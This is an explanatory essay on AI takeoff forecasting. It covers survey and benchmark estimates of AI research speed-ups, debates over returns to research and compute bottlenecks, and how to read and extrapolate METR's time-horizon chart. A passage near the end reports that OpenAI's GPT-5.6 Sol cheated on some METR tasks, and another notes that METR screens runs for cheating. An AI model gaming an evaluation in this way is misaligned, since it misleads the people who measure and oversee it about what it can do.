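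In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In the same report, Anthropic says the model sped up a small training program by an average factor of 52. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a factor of four on the same task. Anthropic warns against treating 52 as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

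Several of OpenAI's other figures, like its agent-workdays, measure effort rather than results. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July statement that the share of research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Without the starting share, readers can't tell whether it rose from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

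The growth model describes the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers usually measure as the yearly fall in the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three estimates that this requirement halves every six to eight months, or falls to roughly a third each year. Other estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16-fold to 60-fold fall each year, but in the computing power later models need to reach a level that others have already reached. Catching up in this way may be easier than advancing the frontier.

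The effect of extra researchers on algorithms depends on how much of research is labour. Ho and Whitfill estimate that frontier labs spend about two-thirds of their research budgets on computing power and one-third on people. In the simplest production formula, multiplying labour by four multiplies total research effort by the cube root of four, or about 1.6. Algorithms that used to become three times as efficient each year would become nearly six times as efficient a year. That would be a big change, but far less than "AI research now goes four times faster", and less still than the eightfold rise in code.

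Direct measurements of this third quantity are scarce. The educational site Globaia reports that METR examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026 and estimated that progress was about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. One would expect AI to help most with such tasks.

### Estimates of r and the dispute over chips

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r from several fields. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson then adjusted upwards, because these studies leave out both improvements made after the main training run and entirely new abilities. Their best guess for AI software was between about 1 and 4.

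But researchers made that progress while their computing power was growing fast. More chips allow more experiments, so the estimates may overstate labour's contribution. For an explosion on fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson therefore cut their guess to between 0.5 and 2, which straddles the threshold.

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in November 2025, reduced r by more. One of their estimates uses data on frontier labs, mainly OpenAI, since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The continuous yearly growth rates were 1.3 for computing power, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency. Weighting computing power and staff by their shares of spending gives research effort a growth rate of about 1.15, so r is 1.1 ÷ 1.15, or just under 1. If computing power stops growing and only labour increases, r is multiplied by labour's share of one-third and falls to about 0.3. Their other estimates,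 based on counts of published papers, had central values above 1, but the same adjustment lowers them to below 1.

The right cut depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. A large automated workforce could also design experiments better, catch bugs before a run and stop the run as soon as the answer is clear. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic improvements helped most at large scale. If that stays true of new algorithms, further improvements would help less and less once the supply of chips stopped growing.

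The answer depends heavily on the assumed formula. Ho and Whitfill's cut assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power. A common alternative treats the two as complements, so that extra labour can't raise the pace of research past a ceiling. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily each can replace the other. If both inputs matter equally at the start, unlimited labour makes research at most 5.7 times faster when ρ is −0.4, and at most 32 times faster when ρ is −0.2. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far labour can replace computing power, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

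A very low ceiling is still hard to believe. A lab whose staff thought ten times more slowly would surely fall far behind today's labs, and it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of faster thinking ran out just above the speed of today's staff. This is a reason to expect large gains from automated labour, but not unlimited ones.

Training a leading model can take months, which could delay the loop much as the chip factory delays the speed explosion. Eth and Davidson reply that labs could use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. After a 30-fold gain, a lab could train in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a bigger model.

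Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, raises a more general difficulty with the standard model, which assumes that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test the improvements in sequence. Trammell therefore adds to the model the rate at which technology improves the ability to use many researchers at once. If that ability keeps up with the number of researchers, the usual result stands. If it lags somewhat, the explosion is slower, and if it lags badly, automation raises the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely. In this model, an r above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion on fixed inputs, though an r below 1 still rules one out. Hardly anyone has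 studied the added rate. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem and seeing when the extra agents start to duplicate one another's work.

However, sceptics can't rule out acceleration just by showing that r is below 1 with fixed chips, because that result covers only one of several feedback loops. Economists hold the number of chips constant to isolate the effect of software, but real companies use their revenue to buy more. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can make overall progress accelerate even when the software loop is too weak to do so by itself.

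### A threshold to measure against

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues turned the argument into a number that AI companies could track. They multiply r by the rise in research effort that comes from a more capable model, and by the rise in capability that comes from more efficient algorithms. They require the product to exceed 1 for acceleration to be self-sustaining.

They measured capability in points on Epoch AI's index. They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. The index rises by about 6.5 points when computing power, or equivalent efficiency, grows by a factor of 2.7. To meet the condition, each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this estimate Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to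 the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when the evidence that AI sped up engineering at all was mixed. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is real and came entirely from those 16 points, each point added about 9%. A twofold gain, which may be closer to the truth, would mean a little over 4% per point.

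That is some evidence against the view that a runaway had already begun, but the margin is small. The paper also lists a recent estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three. With that figure and everything else unchanged, r is about 2 and the threshold drops to roughly 7%, which is below 9%. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising. The two METR researchers in the group call the calibration "very loose" in their note on the paper and say they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

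AI could cross the threshold without getting better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to come first in a narrow set of skills, such as software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Algorithms could then improve faster and faster while the effects on the rest of the economy stayed small or came much later.

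## Check what a capability chart measures

AI companies publish few direct measurements of how much AI speeds up research, so people arguing about takeoff often point to a chart of what AI can do instead. The one they cite most is METR's time-horizon chart, which plots the length of software task that each leading AI completes about half the time against the AI's release date. Length is how long the task takes a person. Each equal step up the chart is a doubling of task length, and the points have followed a rising straight line, so the lengths have grown exponentially. MIT Technology Review wrote that people often misread the chart because its measures are complex, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

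### How METR places a point

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that an AI completes half the time. To measure it, METR needs people and AIs to attempt the same tasks. Until May 2026, the chart used a version of the test with 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scored every attempt.

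People attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times per task, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis by two statisticians at Berkeley. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one attempt of an hour and another of four hours count as two hours. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable times and relied on an expert's figure. Each AI then makes six attempts at every task, and METR staff look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each AI's results:

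log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the AI succeeds on a task that takes people time t. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the t at which p is 50%.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI succeeds on 90% of 15-minute tasks, 75% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 9 to 1, 3 to 1, even, and 1 to 3, so they fall to a third each time the task length quadruples. A logistic curve fits these rates exactly and gives a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of about 42 minutes.

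A successor with three times the odds at every length would succeed on 96%, 90%, 75% and 50% of the tasks, giving it a horizon of 16 hours. The average success rate across the four lengths would rise from 60% to 78%, while the horizon would quadruple. Something similar happens with real AIs. A commenter under shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025) noted that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% on METR's tasks and OpenAI's o3 scored 66%, but Opus 4.5 had about three times the horizon. An enthusiast can accurately quote the tripled horizon and a sceptic the nine-point difference in scores, but neither figure shows that Opus 4.5 is three times as capable as o3.

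The post seems to be wrong that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from METR's choice of a logistic curve. A METR employee replied with a different curve that gave the same trend, and another reader got a similar trend with a method that assumes no particular shape. The employee explained that the trend arises because the task lengths are spread fairly evenly on a doubling scale, AIs' raw scores have risen at a roughly steady rate, and longer tasks are consistently harder for AIs.

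### What the hours do not mean

Thomas Kwa, one of the chart's main authors, listed common misreadings in a January 2026 METR note, *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*. The most basic is reading the horizon as how long an AI can work alone. The horizon measures how much human work the AI can replace, and AIs are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos Preview hits 16hr eval window* made this mistake in May 2026, taking a 16-hour horizon as a sign of "prolonged task execution without human intervention".

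People also treat the number as more precise than it is. METR put Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. A handful of tasks can decide the estimate. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The test had only six tasks lasting two to four hours, and the model failed them all, which lowered the whole curve. The estimate also depends on how the results are analysed. In March, METR (2026) explained that correcting a modelling mistake had cut the horizons of recent AIs by up to 20%.

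The growth rate is much more secure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis under several assumptions about the human times. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every human time is too short by the same factor, correcting the error moves all the points up together and leaves the slope unchanged. The slope would be wrong if the errors grew with task length, which could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers. ErnestScribbler had no data to check whether it did. Kwa stands by the long-run trend of doubling every six to seven months but puts little weight on the exact figure for any one AI.

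A third mistake is to apply the hours to every kind of work. Kwa reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, and estimates that an AI released in 2025 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Even within software, the people METR timed start with no knowledge of the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire. Someone familiar with the code might finish the same task much sooner. Nathan Witkin objected in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and the human sample is small and biased. Both objections give some reason to doubt the hours, but much less reason to doubt the slope of the trend.

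METR's follow-up work found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. A commenter on Transformer therefore thought that critics of the original paper were probably wrong to expect the trend only in software, and recalled that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was one of those critics. Video-understanding tasks are among the exceptions. How long these tasks take humans barely predicted whether an AI would succeed, and a time horizon means little when AIs fail short tasks about as often as long ones.

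Kwa's most useful warning for the takeoff debate is that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. How much an AI speeds up research depends on how long people spend instructing it, waiting for it, checking its output and doing the rest themselves. The chart doesn't record these times, so it can't provide the research speed-up that the growth model requires.

### Equal steps, unequal gains

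Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, found it weird to measure how hard a task is for an AI by the time a person needs for it. Nguyen and Fithian tested this measure by estimating the difficulty of each of METR's 228 tasks from how often each of 26 AIs solved it. To draw its curve, METR assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and found that difficulty did rise by about the same amount with each doubling over most of the range, but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes.

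An AI therefore needed much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold rises and cover the same distance on the chart. It is a mistake to read the quick climb from 3 to 30 minutes as a leap in ability, or the slower climb afterwards as a sign that AI progress is stalling.

The bent curve predicted results left out of the fitting better than the straight one did on all twelve measures. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. The two methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest AIs, so the finding changes the middle of the chart more than its recent end.

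Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the observed exponential growth. METR's calculation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force the points onto a rising line. Nguyen and Fithian also computed an ability score for each AI without the last step, which converts ability into human time. After rescaling, the scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly, so the chart may measure ability better than it measures hours.

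They warn that difficulty could flatten out again, or rise steeply, among tasks longer than those in the test. A future doubling could therefore be much easier or much harder than past ones, which matters for predicting when AI will handle projects that take months. A good fit to past points is not enough to show how far the line can be extended.

### When the test runs out of hard tasks

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, and METR gave no precise estimate because measurements in that range are "unstable". Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to the limit of what the tasks could measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026)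 puts its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

A few tasks can change the measured horizon a lot. Suppose the test for the invented AI with a four-hour horizon has only four 16-hour tasks, the AI solved one of them, and each of the four task lengths counts equally in the fit. If the AI happened to solve one more 16-hour task, the new curve would cross 50% at about 9 hours, more than doubling the horizon.

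METR's Mythos result caused panic on Twitter when it was published in May, and Marcus tried to calm it in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph. He was right that the test could no longer measure the best AI's ability precisely, but a test can run out of hard tasks without any sudden jump in ability, and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours fits either a modest improvement on Opus 4.6 or a very large one. Sceptics still can't dismiss the result on the grounds that the interval is so wide, since even its lower end is well above the highest estimate METR had published by the end of 2025.

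Marcus called Wildeford's worry a red herring, because the same tasks leave "plenty of headroom" if one demands 80% success. They do, but the stricter standard doesn't solve the measurement problem. METR gets its 80% figure from the same two-parameter curve as its 50% figure, so thin data on long tasks affects both. When the invented AI solves its extra 16-hour task, the curve becomes flatter and the 80% horizon falls from 42 minutes to 36, although the AI did no worse on any task. Kwa mentions this quirk in his note.

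The test needed longer tasks, and METR added some in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. According to a report in The Information, relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now complete tasks of about a working week, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. METR also added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reported that METR asked AIs to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of these evaluations useful. The sample is small, but designing evaluations comes much closer than most coding tasks to testing the research taste that full automation would require.

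### Success half the time

Marcus makes a better objection when he says that a graph requiring only 50% success "does not address reliable performance". Nobody has data at 95% or 99%. This is a strong argument against handing AI every task shorter than the horizon, and Kwa agrees that some work isn't worth automating below a 98% success rate. Much depends on how much effort it takes to check the output. As one reader replied to Marcus, a researcher who reviews every result can keep the successes and discard the rest, but a company that sends the output straight to customers can't. AI research includes both kinds of work, so a 50% horizon may matter more for code with good automatic tests than for choosing an expensive experiment.

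The objection is weaker when applied to the trend. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown very similarly, and it expects the same at higher success rates. If the invented AI's successor has a curve with the same slope, its 80% horizon also quadruples, from 42 minutes to nearly three hours. An AI can be unreliable on long tasks while quickly becoming reliable on medium ones. However, both horizons come from one curve, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate measurements would be.

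METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones among them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no AI could reach 99% at any length, so every AI's 99% horizon would be zero. The lack of a figure is therefore weak evidence about whether progress is slower at that level.

By November sceptics had data from inside the companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% success. Converting Epoch AI's capability index into METR's units gave 26.7 hours for the best AI on 1 September. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The gap is good evidence against reading METR's hours as hours of real research. But it doesn't show that the chart is wrong about its own tasks, because METR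 never measured the 26.7 hours and Kwa had already warned that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Impossible tasks could also explain part of the gap, since no AI can reach 80% if a quarter of the work can't be done.

Naam's finding about growth matters more. OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Four months is a short time, but if the difference lasts, the chart will be a poor guide to how soon AI can automate research.

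### Questions to ask of any capability chart

- What is the unit, and does an equal step mean an equal gain everywhere on the scale? Epoch AI's index avoids the trouble with human time, but its points have no meaning outside the index.
- Who or what set the scale? If it was people, ask how skilled they were, how well they knew the work, and what happened to their failed attempts.
- How many tasks are hard enough to tell the newest AIs apart, and how far would a point move if one or two results changed?
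- Which success rate does the chart use, and who would catch the failures?
- Does the argument depend on the level an AI has reached or on the rate of growth? The same chart can be poor evidence for one and good evidence for the other.
- Do the AIs at the top also do well at the work the argument is about? Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six AIs real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, including the two that lead its index.

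## Decide how far a trend can be extended

Even when a chart measures the right thing and its points lie close to a straight line, someone arguing about takeoff has to decide how far to extend the line past the last point. People make two opposite mistakes here: some extend the line simply because it has been straight, and others declare a plateau because every exponential ends.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a third-party summary of METR's data, projects that AI will handle month-long tasks by mid-2027 if horizons keep doubling at the current rate. That is only a few doublings away, but the same calculation can be run for any period, and the results soon become strange. Horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019, or every 129 days if one counts only from 2023. Starting from a 40-hour working week, five more years at the slower rate would give a horizon of nearly eight working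 years, and five years at the faster rate would give about 365 working years. Both rates fit a stretch of past data, but that fit doesn't explain why either should continue.

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the EA Forum, makes the opposite mistake. It correctly says that nothing grows exponentially forever, and compares AI to bacteria, which multiply until they reach the side of the petri dish. It then names five limits (computing power, algorithms, data, scientific progress and the predictability of the world) and concludes that AI will probably level off near the ability of a very intelligent person who knows everything people know. Naming the limits is useful, but the post hardly estimates how much growth each one leaves. It concedes that the data on algorithms show no levelling off so far. A reader replied that he also expected an S-curve, but one that tops out "at far stronger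 than human level".

### Why early data can't show the ceiling

The usual formula for a sigmoid is:

h(t) = C / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here h is the quantity at time t, C is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and m is the turning point, where h reaches half of C. Long before m, the formula is almost the same as the exponential C·e^(k(t − m)). The sigmoid is below that exponential by a fraction of exactly h/C, the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 5% of the ceiling, the sigmoid is 5% below the exponential, a gap too small to see on most charts.

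The table follows an invented time horizon that starts at one hour and at first doubles every four months.

| Month | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 16 | 16 | 15.7 | 13.8 |
| 24 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 36 | 512 | 339 | 84 |

At month 16, the lowest of the three curves is only 14% below the highest. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview, a model in that range, was far too wide to distinguish between them. By month 36, the highest curve is six times the lowest.

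Inferring a ceiling from data is just as hard. Three evenly spaced points determine a sigmoid exactly. Suppose the horizon is 1 hour at month 0 and 4 hours at month 8. If it is 14 hours at month 16, the ceiling is 64 hours. If it is 15 hours, the ceiling is 136 hours, and at 15.8 hours it is about 700. At 16 hours there is no ceiling. A two-hour error in one measurement can therefore change the forecast from an imminent plateau to endless growth.

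METR says it did not fit a sigmoid to its own data partly because small differences can produce "wildly different asymptotes". It also says a sigmoid fits poorly because growth in horizons has shown no sign of slowing. The second reason is weaker, as it was when Anthropic pointed out that its own curves had not yet bent.

### A sigmoid fitted in February 2026

The best-known attempt to find the bend is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026). METR had considered a sigmoid in its original paper and found a turning point far in the future. The 2026 paper fitted one to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and found a turning point of 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. The new sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. If the horizons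 are in minutes, as the size of the errors implies, the typical misses were about 5 and 18 minutes.

Much of that apparently decisive win comes from the choice of scale. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a 10% miss counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to the horizons themselves. On that scale, a 10% miss on a horizon of 150 minutes adds 225 to the total squared error. Overstating GPT-4's four-minute horizon by a factor of two adds only 16, and overstating GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds by a factor of ten adds less than 1. The sigmoid therefore mainly describes the last few models, and five years of earlier data hardly constrain it.

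The comparison was also uneven in other ways. The sigmoid has three adjustable numbers, one more than the exponential. Ge and colleagues measured both errors on the same points they had used for fitting, and they scored METR's line on raw time although METR had fitted it to the logarithm of time. They admit all this and call the comparison "not fair".

They also said that their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast" but to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. The arithmetic of early sigmoids supports their point about fragility. But they went further and concluded that the increase "is not exponential; instead, it is plateauing or possibly linear". *Position*, a later version for the machine learning conference ICML, kept the disclaimer about forecasting but replaced the question in the title with the statement "AI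 Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". Their data can't support that statement, for the same reason that METR's data can't rule out a plateau.

Results for later models soon cast doubt on the curve. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, which this curve places at 6 June 2025. GPT-5, released two months later, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. METR had already published a slightly higher figure for Claude Opus 4.5 in December, though with a wide interval. Eleven days after the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon it now puts at about 12 hours. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview followed in April at 17.4 hours, according to Metavert's reading of METR's data file. The 95% intervals for these two models start at 5.3 and 8.5 hours, both above the ceiling. Three other models from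 those months scored about six hours, but their intervals include the ceiling. METR had switched to a larger set of tasks in January, which shifts individual estimates, but only a nearly threefold shift would bring Opus 4.6 down to the curve.

The simple sigmoid failed within weeks, but the preprint also contains a second model. It uses one sigmoid for the ability of the basic language model and another for the contribution of reasoning, the step-by-step thinking that OpenAI's o1 introduced in September 2024, and multiplies the two. The turning point for basic ability is November 2024 and the one for reasoning is June 2026. The results from early 2026 hardly test this model, because it stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and only then levels off.

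The November figures that Faisal relays also count against that plateau, since they put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week, with horizons still doubling every 3.6 months. But measurements from this period are harder to trust. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The lowest figure would suggest that progress had stalled since February, and the highest a huge leap. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI are also consistent with a slowdown in real research work.

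METR's long-run exponential was also too low. In January 2026 Cotra extended it to the end of the year and got a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours. Because recent growth might have been faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. By March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. Her range was more useful than the line alone would have been, because it reached 40 hours, a working week.

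### How long a mysterious trend should last

Scott Alexander used the Pennsylvania study as his main example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). He accepts that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid but objects that this need not happen "at the exact moment you're doing your analysis". He also cites older forecasts. United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, but in many countries the rates kept falling. The International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted in its yearly *World Energy Outlook* that the growth of solar power would level off, but solar power kept growing at the same rate.

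These examples show that experts can spend years predicting too early that a trend will bend. They don't show how often that happens, because Alexander chose forecasts that had failed. It would also be easy to list trends that people extended too far. His essay includes a possible example, the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h.

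Alexander's main contribution is a rule for trends whose cause nobody understands. Under this rule, known as Lindy's law, such a trend should last about as long again as it has lasted already. He illustrates it with a geyser. A geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago is very unlikely to erupt in the next hour, because you would have to have arrived at the very end of an enormous interval, but one that last erupted ten minutes ago is quite likely to erupt within the hour.

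The rule follows from one assumption, that you are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. Call its age T. The trend will last at least t more years only if the part already over, T, is at most T/(T + t) of its whole life. A random moment is equally likely to fall at any fraction of that life, so:

chance of lasting at least t more years = T / (T + t)

A trend that began in 2019 and was seven years old in 2026 has a 7/9 chance of lasting at least two more years. Its chance of ending within two years is 2/9, or about 22%, which is Alexander's figure.

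Setting the chance to one half gives t = T, so seven years is the *median*. Alexander says that a process continues that long "on average", but the formula has no finite average, because very long durations are too probable. There is a 10% chance that the trend ends within about nine months and a 10% chance that it lasts at least another 63 years. Anyone who quotes the rule as "AI will keep improving for seven more years" is presenting an outcome with a 50% chance as a firm prediction.

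The answer also depends on when the trend began. Alexander mentions 2017 as another possible start, which lowers the chance that the trend will end within two years to 18%. A much later start is just as easy to defend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several ways of describing progress since 2023. On three of four measures, including METR's horizons, separate straight lines for reasoning models and earlier models worked best, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. If the current trend began with the first reasoning models in September 2024, it was about a year and a half old in spring 2026, which raises the chance to 57%.

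The date to count from depends on the claim. Someone who says that AI will keep improving can count from 2017 or 2019, but a claim that horizons will keep doubling every four months can only count from when they started to do so. The faster trend could also end without a plateau, if growth returned to its earlier pace.

Alexander uses the rule to shift the burden of proof to people who say that AI will never reach some alarming level. He says they should either present a model of the process or explain why they reject the rule's default. That's fair, but people who are confident that AI will reach that level should do the same, because under the rule, a seven-year-old trend has more than a one in five chance of ending within two years.

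### The case for drawing the bend

LessWrong writer Gordon Seidoh Worley has argued that exponentials are always the wrong model of growth, because the resources that feed growth always run out. In Worley's view, a chart that only goes up is half a model, and people who look at such charts make foolish financial decisions. If forecasters had asked when the gains from making language models bigger would run out, they could have seen earlier that later gains would need another source.

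Readers replied that a model need only be right over the range it is used for. A physics student can treat gravity as constant when calculating a baseball's path, although gravity weakens with height. And if the real ceiling is a hundred times higher than today's level, a sigmoid with its turning point at the present day is worse than an exponential extended only to next year. Worley says we may be nowhere near the limits of growth, so the argument doesn't show when growth will slow. Its useful part is the demand that forecasters say which resources will run out and roughly when. One reader had done this when he bet $250 that the length of tasks AI can do would grow more slowly than an exponential. He based the bet on a list of reasons specific to AI rather than on a fitted sigmoid.

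Ge and colleagues model exponential AI progress as the product of several technologies, each following its own sigmoid. Suppose there are three, and each doubles the total every year while it is far below its ceiling, so that together they produce eightfold annual growth. When one reaches its ceiling, growth falls to fourfold, then to twofold when the next does, and it stops when all three are exhausted. The researchers prove a general version of this for evenly spaced turning points. Only a new technology can restore the pace, as they think reasoning did when the gains from larger models were fading. They think METR's forecast depends on such breakthroughs continuing, which nobody can guarantee.

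Other industries have run out of breakthroughs. A series of inventions cut the cost of nails by more than 90%, but it has hardly fallen since the mid-twentieth century. Alexander describes a similar pattern in the airspeed record, where one engine replaced another until nobody had enough reason to pay for the next. He and the Pennsylvania researchers therefore agree on more than their titles suggest. They mainly disagree about how often AI will get another advance as large as reasoning. Ge and colleagues say that curve-fitting can't answer this question and leave it to people who know the technology.

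### From inputs to a range

A better way to extend a trend is to start with the inputs that drive it. For time horizons, these include computing power, better algorithms, suitable training tasks and the work of human and automated researchers. Each input's growth could end for its own reason, such as a limit on what investors will pay or on how fast companies can build data centres.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, notes that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expects a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027. It expects this because reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, will by then take up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A lab that uses 1% of its computing power for this training can increase that tenfold with little effect on its budget. Once the share reaches 50%,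 it can at most double without a bigger budget. People can check this forecast because it specifies what would have to change and when. As of November 2026, METR's results showed no slowdown, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year. The forecast could still prove right by the end of 2027.

When one input stops growing, the trend usually slows rather than stops. Suppose, for example, that horizons grow tenfold a year, and that computing power and everything else contribute equally, each multiplying horizons by about 3.2. If computing power stopped growing and nothing else changed, horizons would still more than triple every year.

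Nobody can predict exactly when each input will run out, so a forecast should cover several curve shapes. The next table starts from a horizon of 40 hours, roughly METR's estimate for the best model in November 2026. The steady gain equals the rise from about 17 hours in April to 40 in November, and the sigmoid has an arbitrary ceiling of 100 hours.

| Shape | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 3 years |
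|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 71 hours | 400 hours | 41,000 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 54 hours | 130 hours | 1,400 hours |
| Steady gain of 3.3 hours a month | 50 hours | 80 hours | 160 hours |
| Sigmoid with a ceiling of 100 hours | 54 hours | 87 hours | 100 hours |

The choice of shape hardly matters three months ahead, but the highest figure is five times the lowest after a year and about 400 times the lowest after three years. A debater can therefore rely on the trend for a claim about the next three months. Anyone making a claim about three years ahead has to defend their choice of shape with evidence about the inputs, because the result depends almost entirely on that choice. Some forecasters also consider curves that rise faster than an exponential, which would widen the range further.

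The last step is to test the shapes on data that wasn't used to fit them. Ge and colleagues could have fitted their sigmoid without the models released after June 2025 and checked how well it predicted them, though with only 15 points the check would have been rough. Epoch AI ran a more thorough test on eight shapes. It fitted each shape to the early data, measured the errors on all the later data, then added one more point to the early data and repeated the process. It chose in advance to judge the shapes mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. The pair of straight lines did best, but several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so Epoch AI would not name a precise growth rate.

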